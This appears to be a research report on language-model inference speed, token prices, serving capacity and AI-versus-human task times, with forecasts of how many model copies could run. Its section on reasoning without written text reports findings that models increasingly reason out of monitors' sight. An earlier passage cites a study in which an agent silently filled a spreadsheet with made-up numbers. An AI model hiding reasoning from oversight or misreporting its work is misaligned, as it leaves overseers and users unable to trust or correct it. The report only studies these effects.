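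*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) reports that speculative decoding made Google's T5-XXL model two to three times faster. In Erdil's model, it raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second and the cost per token by only about 12%. The gain in throughput is smaller. Epoch AI estimates it at 1.6 to 2 times for the whole system, because speculative decoding doesn't speed up prefill or help once arithmetic is the limit.

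### Keeping the weights on the chip

Some manufacturers avoid high-bandwidth memory by putting the weights in SRAM, a faster kind of memory built into the processor. Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 GB of SRAM. Its CS-4 system, announced in August 2026, reads that memory at 43,000 TB per second, about 75 times the bandwidth of the 72-chip NVIDIA rack. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, expect it to give each user nearly 4,000 tokens per second on frontier models, compared with about 100 on GPUs serving a reasonable number of users.

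The gain in speed is much smaller than the gain in bandwidth. Cerebras advertises about 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's Rubin chip, but at most 30 times the speed of GPUs. Erdil noticed the same pattern in chips from Groq, which also makes SRAM processors. Those chips had about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100 but generated tokens only two to three times as fast.

SRAM is also expensive and takes up a lot of space on the chip. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) point out in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* that a current GPU has 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory, more than six times what fits on a Cerebras wafer. A model with 1.6 trillion weights needs about 20 Cerebras systems to run with its longest prompts, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. The larger setup costs over $20 million, or roughly $80,000 in equipment per copy. Ma and Patterson conclude that SRAM alone is not enough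 for large models, and note that both Cerebras and Groq later had to add external memory.

NVIDIA now sells systems that combine Groq's processors with GPUs. Each Groq 3 chip has only 500 MB of SRAM, so a rack of 256 holds 128 GB. The GPUs handle prefill and the part of decode that reads the KV cache, and the Groq chips do most of the remaining work on each token. The Groq chips can also run the small model in speculative decoding, while the GPUs check its drafts.

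## How have speed and price changed, and where are they heading?

Steinhardt estimated that in April 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 generated about 8 tokens per second, close to the pace of compressed thought in Korba's study (8.4 tokens per second). By late 2026 OpenAI's strongest models ran at around 50 tokens per second for ordinary customers, and a few customers could use one at up to 750. Published speeds are not always comparable, because some describe a typical day while others are peaks or come from a single test.

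### Ordinary service

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, measures commercial models several times a day through the interfaces that customers use. Its *GPT-6 Astra* lists 45 to 49 tokens per second for the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Speeds in ordinary service also drift. The latest reading at the model's highest reasoning setting is 45, but Artificial Analysis has at other times shown 54 and, on its Korean page, 71.

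Other large models run at similar speeds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran at 68 tokens per second in February 2026, according to *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026). *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* lists 78 tokens per second for a 1.6-trillion-weight Chinese model released in August. Lighter models are faster. *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (MEO Advisors, 2026), a ranking based on Artificial Analysis data from June, lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 222 tokens per second and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 358. The fastest model in the ranking is Mercury 2, a diffusion model, at 1,075.

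Speed rose from 8 tokens per second to between 45 and 78 in about three and a half years, multiplying by roughly 1.6 to 2 each year. Ordinary service is still not far above 35 tokens per second, the minimum customers expect according to Epoch AI's estimate of world capacity.

The speed at which a model generates text is a poor guide to how long a customer waits for an answer. GPT-6 Astra takes 3 seconds to begin its visible answer at the lowest reasoning setting and 200 seconds at the highest. At 45 tokens per second, 200 seconds is enough to generate about 9,000 hidden tokens. An average task in Artificial Analysis' main test takes 3.1 minutes at the lowest setting and 19.2 minutes at the highest, although the model generates tokens at almost the same speed in both.

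### Paying for speed

Until 2026, customers who wanted a much faster model usually had to use a smaller or more specialised one. OpenAI followed that pattern in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a programming model that runs on Cerebras chips at more than 1,000 tokens per second. Anthropic instead sold a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 itself, which according to Edwards runs at about 2.5 times the standard speed, or roughly 170 tokens per second.

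In June the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi reported that a model with a trillion weights generated more than 1,000 tokens per second, with a peak of about 1,200. Xiaomi MiMo's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) describes the service as about ten times as fast as the ordinary version at three times the price. It ran on a single server with eight standard GPUs, using TileRT and an improved form of speculative decoding. Xiaomi offered it only from 9 to 23 June, to customers whose applications it approved.

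That is close to the price Steinhardt's k² rule predicts for a tenfold gain in speed, and a much smaller penalty than the 30-fold loss of throughput that Shan and colleagues measured. Xiaomi called the price promotional, so it may not have covered the cost.

In August, OpenAI released a fast service for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models, as a limited preview for selected companies. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives its speed as "up to 750" tokens per second, up to 14 times the speed of Standard service, which implies about 54 for Standard. Neither OpenAI nor Cerebras, whose chips run the service, gave an average when they announced it. OpenAI had already mentioned 750 tokens per second when it announced the GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, and mtslive, in *The Sol Also Rises*, compared that figure with about 100 for OpenAI's existing fast mode in Codex and 150 for Anthropic's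 on Opus 4.8.

Whole tasks sped up by less than token generation did. Cerebras (2026) reports that Ultrafast finished a sample of professional tasks, such as legal and financial documents, 5.6 times as fast as the standard service. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it was 6.9 times as fast. One explanation is that faster chips shorten only part of each task. If a task takes 100 minutes and 88.5 of them are spent generating tokens, generating 14 times as fast cuts those 88.5 minutes to 6.3. The other 11.5 minutes don't change, so the task takes about 18 minutes, which is 5.6 times as fast. The service may also have run below its maximum speed for much of the test.

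OpenAI has since added Ultrafast to its general price list. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Ultrafast costs six times the Standard rate for GPT-6 Astra. For the newer GPT-6.2 models, it costs three times the Standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. The list doesn't include speeds, so the 750 figure is still for an older model.

A faster copy costs more per hour because each token costs more and the copy produces more of them. At the Standard price of $50 per million output tokens, a copy of GPT-6 Astra running continuously at 45 tokens per second produces 162,000 tokens an hour and costs $8.10. If Ultrafast ran the same model at 750 tokens per second, the copy would produce 2.7 million tokens an hour at $300 per million and cost $810, which is 100 times as much for about 17 times the speed.

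Several higher figures come from smaller models or special tests. NVIDIA's 256-chip Groq 3 LPX rack reached 3,400 tokens per second in August 2026 on a model with only 31 billion weights. If speed falls with the square root of model size, as in Erdil's model, a trillion-weight model, which is about 32 times larger, would reach about 600 on the same equipment (3,400 divided by the square root of 32). EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports that speed for one agent with a 72-chip NVIDIA rack to itself. A single agent on the same rack had reached 596 about a month earlier, but it is unclear from the readings whether the model, the software or something else made the difference. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 1,205 in a separate test designed for low delay.

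Speed depends on the hardware as well as the model. AI Prompt Packs' *Cerebras Runs Trillion-Parameter AI Model 7x Faster Than Any GPU Cloud* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens per second on Cerebras chips. That was 6.7 times the speed of the fastest GPU provider and 23 times the speed of the median one, which works out to about 146 and 43 tokens per second for those providers.

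The table lists the main speed readings by date. The fourth column divides each by 8.4 tokens per second, the rate of compressed thought.

| Date | Model | Tokens per second | Multiple of compressed thought | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | GPT-4 | 8 | 1 | Ordinary service |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68 | 8 | Ordinary service |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Over 1,000 | Over 119 | Company's figure, smaller model |
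| June 2026 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed | 1,000 to 1,200 | 119 to 143 | Company's figure and peak, two-week trial |
| August 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 78 | 9 | Listed speed |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 750 | Up to 89 | Ceiling, selected customers |
| August 2026 | 31-billion-weight model on Groq 3 LPX | 3,400 | 405 | Special hardware, small model |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 848 | 101 | One session |
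| Late 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 45 to 49 | 5 to 6 | Ordinary service |

### The price of a given ability

The fairest way to follow prices is to fix a level of ability, such as a test score, and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Using this method, Epoch AI finds that the cost of running language models has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score chosen.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate a much lower figure, 5 to 10 times a year. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, taking old prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website. They then fitted a trend to the cost of achieving a constant score. This figure covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. With all models included, the decline is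 smaller by almost a factor of two.

Several choices account for the gap between the two estimates. Epoch AI's earlier work tracked the price per token, while Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cost of the whole test, so a model that is cheap per token but uses far more tokens doesn't look cheaper than it is. Gundlach and colleagues also use data that start in April 2024, after the first steep price cuts, and include many more models for each test.

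Prices have fallen fastest for the strongest models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost of scores in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software repairs, is based on only 21 prices from 19 models, and its margin of error is wide enough to include no decline.

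Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms account for a factor of about 3 a year. They looked only at open-weight models, where competition keeps prices near cost, and divided out the falling price of hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that AI chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying the two factors gives about 4.5, just below the 5-to-10 range, and competition between sellers may explain some of the difference.

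### Why a task does not get cheaper as fast as a token

The cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens the task takes. If the price falls tenfold and a new model writes ten times as many tokens, the customer pays the same. Gundlach and colleagues found that the bill for running a whole test on a typical new model stayed flat or rose while the price of any given score fell sharply. This happened because people wanted better answers, and the models that supplied them were larger and reasoned for longer.

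GPT-6 Astra shows the effect within a single model. In Artificial Analysis' main test, it wrote 10.3 million output tokens at its lowest reasoning setting and 54.3 million at its highest. At $50 per million, the output alone cost about $515 and $2,715 respectively, and the score rose from 43 to 57.

Agents cost more to run because the model rereads the accumulated text at every step. In Epoch AI's model, a programming agent typically reads 25,000 tokens and writes 1,000 per step. At GPT-6 Astra's Standard prices, the reading costs 25 cents and the writing 5 cents. OpenAI charges a tenth of the input price for text it has recently processed and stored, which can cut the reading cost to 2.5 cents, but the amount of text still grows as the task gets longer.

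A model with higher token prices does not always cost more per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's token prices at 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet in a passage quoted by Willison, it reports that the two models cost about the same at maximum effort on its programming tests, and that Astra scored two points higher. Astra used fewer tokens than any other agent in those tests. Estimating the cost of having AI do a job therefore requires the token count as well as the token prices.

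### Capacity and demand

Whether fast service becomes common depends partly on how many chips there are to spare. At the end of 2025, the world had about 3.4 million of NVIDIA's newest chips, which made up roughly 40% of its AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated that if they all ran a model like Kimi K2.6, they could generate 20 billion tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000, which long-running agents often have.

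Epoch AI projects that this capacity will grow about 3.4-fold a year. Arithmetic speed is growing at that rate and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold a year, and in the long run the slower-growing of the two limits capacity. Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year, judging by the number of tokens Google handles and an outside estimate for all providers.

The level of demand is much less certain than its growth. Epoch AI estimated it by supposing that 47% of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, the share of developers who use AI daily, used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's employees average about a million output tokens a day, which would put demand at about 200 million tokens per second. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough to buy about 25 million tokens from Kimi K2.6, which would put demand at about 4 billion.

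If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to capacity grows 2.9-fold each year (10 ÷ 3.4). The table shows how long demand would take to catch up at that rate, starting from Epoch AI's figures.

| Prompt length | Tokens per second the chips could write | Time to catch up, high demand | Time to catch up, low demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 1.5 years | 4.3 years |
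| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 5 months | 3.2 years |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | Already short | 10 months |

These times depend on loose assumptions. The supply figure leaves out more than half of the world's AI computing power, and the demand figure covers only programmers and mixes models of unknown size. Capacity may also be growing faster than Epoch AI first projected. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power itself had grown 2.6-fold. At that rate, the ratio of demand to capacity would still rise 2.2-fold a year, so a shortage would come later than first projected.

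Demand cannot outgrow supply for long, because some users would have to go without. Epoch AI expects the price of the strongest models to rise for those willing to pay, while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper models, which are improving quickly. A shortage would also give operators a reason to keep batches large, since a chip produces the most tokens that way. Speeds will therefore probably vary more, with ordinary service staying slow while a minority of users pay for copies that run ten or twenty times as fast.

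### How two forecasts have fared

In 2023, Steinhardt's median forecast was that language models would run at 5 times human speed in 2030. That is 42 tokens per second, using Korba's figure of 8.4 tokens per second for compressed thought. Steinhardt added that an operator willing to pay more could reach 125 times human speed, or 1,050 tokens per second. This matches the k² rule for k = 5, which multiplies speed by 25 and cost per token by 5.

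Ordinary service reached Steinhardt's 2030 median of 42 tokens per second about four years early. GPT-6 Astra runs at 45 to 49, and some of its rivals are faster. The median implies that speed grows about 1.26 times a year from GPT-4's level in 2023, but actual growth has been 1.6 to 2 times a year. Speeds are also close to the higher figure. Xiaomi's trillion-weight model ran at about 1,000 to 1,200 tokens per second for two weeks, at three times the usual price, and GPT-5.6 Sol's maximum of 750 is 29% below the higher figure. The forecast could still come true in 2030 if operators use future chips to run much larger models, since by Erdil's rule a model 16 times the size runs at a quarter of the speed, but the median now looks too low.

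AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which the leading company's AI runs at 230 tokens per second in early 2027, about 27 times the speed of compressed thought. Standard service in late 2026 is three to five times slower than that, and the fast modes from Anthropic and OpenAI are also slower, at roughly 100 to 170 tokens per second. Ultrafast's maximum speed is more than three times the scenario's figure. The fastest service is the better comparison because the scenario concerns what a company runs for its own research, and OpenAI's own developers already use Ultrafast to investigate outages and shorten the cycle of experiments. By that comparison, the forecast was too cautious about speed, at least for a small number of copies.

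Dean forecasts 500 words per second, or about 670 tokens per second, for the end of 2027. GPT-5.6 Sol's maximum speed passed that in August 2026. But Sol is far less capable than the system Dean has in mind. Dean also expects a million copies to run at that speed, whereas OpenAI was still limiting Ultrafast to selected customers because it lacked the capacity to offer it more widely.

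## Does generating text faster mean thinking faster?

Steinhardt's and Dean's forecasts convert tokens per second into multiples of human thinking speed. The conversion assumes that a model that writes twelve times as fast as a person thinks is also thinking twelve times as fast. Some writers compare hardware speeds instead, which gives multiples in the millions.

### Clock speeds and neurons

Erdil argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) that it is a mistake to estimate how fast AI systems think by comparing a chip's clock speed with the firing rate of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Erdil attributes the comparison to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. A GPU's clock, the regular signal that paces its operations, ticks about a billion times a second, while synapses typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second. Dividing one rate by the other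 would suggest that AI systems think between 10 million and a billion times as fast as people.

Erdil objects that a GPU does nothing useful in one tick. On an A100, reading from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. With other delays, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or 6,300 ticks. One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A language model with 100 layers needs at least 200 multiplications in sequence, so a forward pass takes about 20 milliseconds and the model generates 50 tokens per second. Each token therefore takes about 28 million ticks, which removes most or all of the supposed advantage.

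Operators now generate text much faster than Erdil's figure of 50 tokens per second. The gains came from speculative decoding, better software and memory built into the processor rather than from faster clocks, so the argument against comparing clocks with neurons still holds.

Erdil also compares total computing capacity. One estimate puts the brain at the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, about the same as an H100 GPU. A leading model's forward pass took between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations in 2024, so hardware with the brain's capacity could have run the model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. Erdil concludes that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. By these figures, a person thinking at 8.4 tokens per second uses about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per token, 120 to 1,200 times as many as the model.

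A commenter on the post objected that a chip's rating describes arithmetic that users can get out of it, whereas the brain's describes activity inside the brain, and some process using less computation might produce the same thoughts. Erdil replied that the computation a system uses today matters even if someone later finds a way to do the same work with less. That is a fair point, but the number of operations behind an answer doesn't determine how soon the answer arrives.

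### Speed and quality

Erdil's second argument is that serial speed tends to fall as systems handle harder and more varied work. GPT-3.5 generated tokens faster than GPT-4, but Erdil would call GPT-4 the faster thinker on any nontrivial task. A calculator would count as a faster thinker than either if output speed were the only measure. Computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times as fast as people do, but Erdil estimates that a model generating 50 tokens per second writes only about 20 times as fast as a quick typist.

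This trade-off holds for a given chip, but chips and software improve. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, and they run at least five times as fast. Higher quality now mainly requires generating more tokens, so GPT-6 Astra takes about six times as long per task at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest.

Several commenters thought models already worked far faster than people. One calculated that 50 tokens per second is about 5 lines of code per second, or 18,000 an hour, easily 100 times what an average developer writes. That commenter conceded that models in 2024 could write little except routine code. Another claimed that whenever AI has been able to do a task, it has done it far faster than people.

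Erdil answered with the example of chess. Around 1997, programs on ordinary computers could play as well as the best humans only if they had orders of magnitude more time to think. IBM's Deep Blue, which was about as strong as the world champion Garry Kasparov, needed a supercomputer. Erdil suspects that people overlook periods when machines need much more time to match humans, because they don't say a machine can do a task until it beats the best humans. One commenter doubted the example, because human players also improve with more time and back then may have gained more from it than the programs did.

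The most useful suggestion in the thread was to compare speeds only on tasks that both people and AI systems can do, since a system that cannot solve a problem is neither faster nor slower at it than a person. The commenter who proposed this estimated that the language models of the time worked at 10 to 100 times human speed on shared tasks, but offered no measurements.

None of this sets a limit on future systems. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the writer Gwern argues that no law of nature makes the pace of human thought a maximum. Gwern gives the example of a program that a 70-billion-weight model on Cerebras chips wrote in about 1.5 seconds, and would not be surprised if a combination of improvements cut that to 10 milliseconds. This is a guess, and nobody has built such a system. The improvements include faster chips, some with a model's weights permanently wired in, and ways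 to reduce how much the model has to write, such as a programming language and vocabulary so compact that a whole program takes a handful of tokens. Writing less could let a model finish many times sooner without generating more tokens per second.

### Timing a task instead of counting words

The task-based ratio avoids having to estimate how much thinking a token represents. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At 100 tokens per second, 100,000 tokens take 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) and 1 million take 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). Dividing the person's 3,600 seconds by these times gives task-based ratios of 3.6 and 0.36, compared with a word-based ratio of 12 at the same speed.

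The two ratios differ because the model writes much more than a person would think in words. At Korba's rate of 380 words a minute, a person thinks the equivalent of about 30,400 tokens in an hour. GPT-5 used 3.3 to 33 times as many, and dividing 12 by those multiples gives 3.6 and 0.36 again.

| Tokens per second | Word-based ratio | Time for 100,000 tokens | Task-based ratio | Time for 1 million tokens | Task-based ratio |
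|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 37 minutes | 1.6 | 6.2 hours | 0.16 |
| 100 | 12 | 17 minutes | 3.6 | 2.8 hours | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 119 | 1.7 minutes | 36 | 17 minutes | 3.6 |

At 1,000 tokens per second, the model is faster than the person even on the tasks that need the most tokens. These times include only text generation. If the agent also spent ten minutes waiting for tests and other software, its time would rise from 1.7 minutes to 11.7, and its speed advantage over the person would fall from 36 times to about 5 times.

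The human hour is also uncertain because it is based on METR's task times. The testers' unfamiliarity with the work makes these times too long, but two of METR's other choices make them too short. METR (2026) left out people's failed attempts and averaged the successful ones with the geometric mean, which gives less weight to slow attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is 2 hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is 2.5. METR estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher overall, which would raise the ratio from 3.6 to 4.5.

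METR does not publish how long agents take, because the time varies greatly with the provider and the setup. Its page on time horizons says only that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. That fits the ratio of 3.6 but not 0.36. The 0.36 figure may be too low if the largest token counts come from failed runs or include text that the model reread rather than wrote.

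GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models seem to need less text for the same work. In a simulation on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. Astra's ordinary serial speed is no higher than Sol's, so most of the saving probably comes from writing less or taking fewer steps. A word-based ratio would not reflect this gain. At 45 tokens per second, a model can generate at most 108,000 tokens in 40 minutes, but calculating a new task-based ratio would also require human times for the same tasks. If a newer model needs half as many tokens as GPT-5 for an hour's work, every task-based ratio in the table doubles.

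### People and agents on the same work

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. The researchers hired 48 qualified freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Four agent setups, based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models of the time, attempted the same tasks. The researchers recorded every action and checked the results with programs that also gave credit for intermediate steps.

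On tasks that both agents and people completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.117). The study's summary describes this as "88.3% faster", which sounds like less than double the speed.

The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. Some failures were hard to spot. One agent could not read figures from images of bills, so it put plausible made-up numbers in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another failed to read the company reports it had received and looked for replacements on the web.

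The time a manager saves depends on these failures. Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes and an agent 7, the agent fails half the time, and checking each result takes 10 minutes. On average the job then takes 7 + 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 47 minutes, only 1.3 times as fast as the person alone. Wang and colleagues saw something similar among the freelancers who used AI tools themselves. Those who handed a single step to AI worked 24.3% faster, but those who handed over the whole task took longer than people working without AI, partly because they had to check and correct the output.

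The 2025 failure rates are out of date, since models have improved a great deal. The distinction between raw speed and speed after checking still matters, and the right measure depends on the question. A manager who wants a usable report has to include the time spent checking it. An agent deleting files does damage at its raw speed, whether or not anyone would accept its work.

*Tendem* (2026) compared a platform that combines AI and human workers with freelancers and with AI alone. The AI systems working alone did some tasks quickly and cheaply, but many of their outputs failed to meet the requirements. The platform was significantly faster than the freelancers, had a lower median cost and produced better work.

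On harder research, there may be no ratio between AI and human speed. The Decoder reports that METR tested six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two of the contest's most active contributors estimated that each 1% improvement took people about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that did not work. The AI models started from a highly optimised version and could spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions. Generating text faster would have given them more attempts without making each attempt more likely to work.

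### Why the ratio changes from task to task

Tasks that are harder for people aren't always harder for AI systems. GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. But on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A single speed ratio for "two-hour tasks" would average over tasks that the model does easily and tasks it can't do.

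Agents are fast partly because of how they work. In Wang and colleagues' study, agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including slides and logos, while people mostly used ordinary applications. Programs are ideal for cleaning a spreadsheet with 10,000 rows but much less helpful for reading a photographed receipt. METR gives similar reasons for agents' speed on software. They often write code in one go instead of in stages, and they need to look up fewer things.

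In other fields, the time a task takes a person may be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. When METR extended its method to other benchmarks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), it left out of the main analysis those where the odds of failure rose by a factor of less than 1.28 with each doubling of human time. METR expects time horizons for economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Token use also varies by field. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would need to think through the job.

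### Reasoning that leaves no text

A model can also reason without writing anything down. The layers of a single forward pass can work through several steps of a problem before the model generates a token. Researchers measure this ability by making the model answer without writing out any steps first.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. One reason is that models can do more without writing out their steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. Earlier models could do this only for problems that take those students at most 6 minutes.

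Tokens per second is almost meaningless for such a problem. Astra begins its visible answer after about 3 seconds at its lowest reasoning setting. If it answers that quickly when a person would need 40 minutes, its task-based ratio is about 800 (2,400 seconds ÷ 3), but its word-based ratio at ordinary speed is still 5.

The 40-minute figure has weaker support outside mathematics. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tests Astra on 37 benchmarks without hidden reasoning tokens. It estimates that Astra succeeds half the time on problems that take people 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. But Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and a curve fitted to the short-answer ones gave 2.5 hours. To correct for the lack of hard problems, the paper adds ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assumes that Astra would score zero on them, which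 lowers the estimate to about 19 minutes. A reader questioned that assumption, and other reasonable choices gave medians from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. For success 80% of the time, the estimate falls to about a minute and a half.

Astra's results without written reasoning were also very uneven. It made no mistakes in following a chain of look-ups and got 99.9% on causal reasoning, but only 31% on sudoku and 15% on KenKen, another number puzzle. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each competition mathematics problem raised its score by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they presumably help because the model computes at every token it reads, so extra tokens let it do more computation. Counting only the tokens a model writes leaves out this work as well.

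Unwritten reasoning will probably become more common, even if developers don't aim for it, because they already try to make models better at predicting text. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and other researchers at OpenAI found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at prediction. Some changes to a model's design have the same effect.

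The text that models do write is also becoming denser. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played unfamiliar games that came without instructions. Astra kept track of each game and planned its moves in its own shorthand, and it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. One token of this shorthand may convey as much as several ordinary words, so Korba's words per minute are an even less suitable measure for it.

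For now, serial speed still limits how soon an agent finishes a long task. OpenAI reports that Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex work, which suggests that it has to write much of that reasoning down. An agent that works for hours therefore spends much of its time generating text.

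## How many copies can run at once, and what do they add?

An operator who cannot make one agent finish a long task sooner can still run more agents. Forecasters' estimates of how many one company could run range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. Some count copies and others count human-equivalent workers, and these numbers can differ widely because the same chips can run a few fast copies or many slow ones. A million copies that each write 84 tokens per second produce as much text as 10 million people thinking at Korba's rate.

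To estimate how many copies can run at once, forecasters divide the computing used to train a model by the computing needed to run it, the tokens a company serves by the tokens one worker needs, or a company's computing power by an estimate of the brain's.

### Reusing the chips that trained the model

A company that has just trained a model already has the chips to run it. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Generating one token takes 3.5 × 10¹¹, so the same amount of computation would produce about 900 billion tokens. A person thinking at 500 tokens a minute, which is Korba's 380 words, would need about 3,400 years without a break to produce as many.

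Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so the compute used to train a model could generate about three tokens for every token of training data. When training compute grows a hundredfold, developers usually make the model ten times larger and train it on ten times as much data. The compute used for training could then generate only ten times as many tokens with the larger model.

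Steinhardt used this rule in 2023 to forecast 2030. A training run of 10²⁸ operations, about 33,000 times GPT-3's, would give 180 times as many work-years (the square root of 33,000), or about 620,000. GPT-3 was about four times too large for the computation used to train it, and correcting for that raises the figure to 2.5 million. After allowing for a shortage of good training text, Steinhardt settled on 1.8 million work-years, with even odds that the true figure lies between 0.4 and 10 million. As described, Steinhardt's steps multiply to nearer 1.4 million, but the difference is small next to that range.

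The number of workers the chips could support at once depends on how long the training took. If the run lasted 1.2 years, which Steinhardt treats as the upper limit, they could support 1.5 million (1.8 million work-years ÷ 1.2 years). If it lasted 100 days, a common length for large models, the same training would need more chips, which could support about 6.6 million workers.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had given a much larger estimate in 2022, writing that the developer of the first human-level AI could use its training chips to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Steinhardt, who cites the figure as 100 million, points out that it assumes a training run of 10³⁰ operations, 100 times Steinhardt's own assumption. By the square-root rule, a run that size should give 10 times as many work-years, or 18 million.

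Forecasters also disagree about how much computing future models will need to run. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, calculated that the chips that trained GPT-4 could generate 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. He expected the computing needed per token to rise tenfold with each generation while the available computing rose a hundredfold, which gives 3 million copies of the next model and 30 million of the one after. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, assumed that better algorithms would keep the computing needed per token flat and expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

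The number of workers a company's chips could run depends heavily on whether the computation per token grows with the training budget. A project for a BlueDot Impact course on AI safety assumed that the largest feasible training run in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ operations over 100 days, which implies chips that perform 2.3 × 10²² operations per second. If the computation per token rises in step with the training budget, these chips could generate about 105,000 tokens per second, enough for 12,500 workers at Korba's rate. If it stays at GPT-4's level, they could generate about 86 billion tokens per second, enough for 10 billion workers.

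The project's estimates, which cover various years and methods, average 2.8 billion. Without the ten highest and ten lowest, the average is 61 million. When estimates differ by factors of thousands, the largest few mostly determine the average, so neither figure deserves much weight.

The number of training chips may also be the wrong basis for estimating how many copies could run. A reader of the project objected that a company whose AI could do any remote job would outbid everyone else for rented chips, until its copies were running on most of the world's computing capacity. The reply was that existing contracts would tie up much of that capacity at first. This disagreement about timing matters for a sudden failure, because only the chips an operator can get within hours or days could contribute to one.

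### Tokens served and the size of a brain

Epoch AI started by estimating, in two ways, how much text OpenAI's models were writing each day around September 2025. The first estimate was based on computing capacity. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for running models, which could generate 10 to 100 trillion GPT-5 tokens a day at the 5% to 30% of capacity that such chips typically achieve. The second was based on the roughly 4 billion messages ChatGPT sent each day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for customers who use the models through their own software, that makes 20 trillion tokens. The combined estimate has a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

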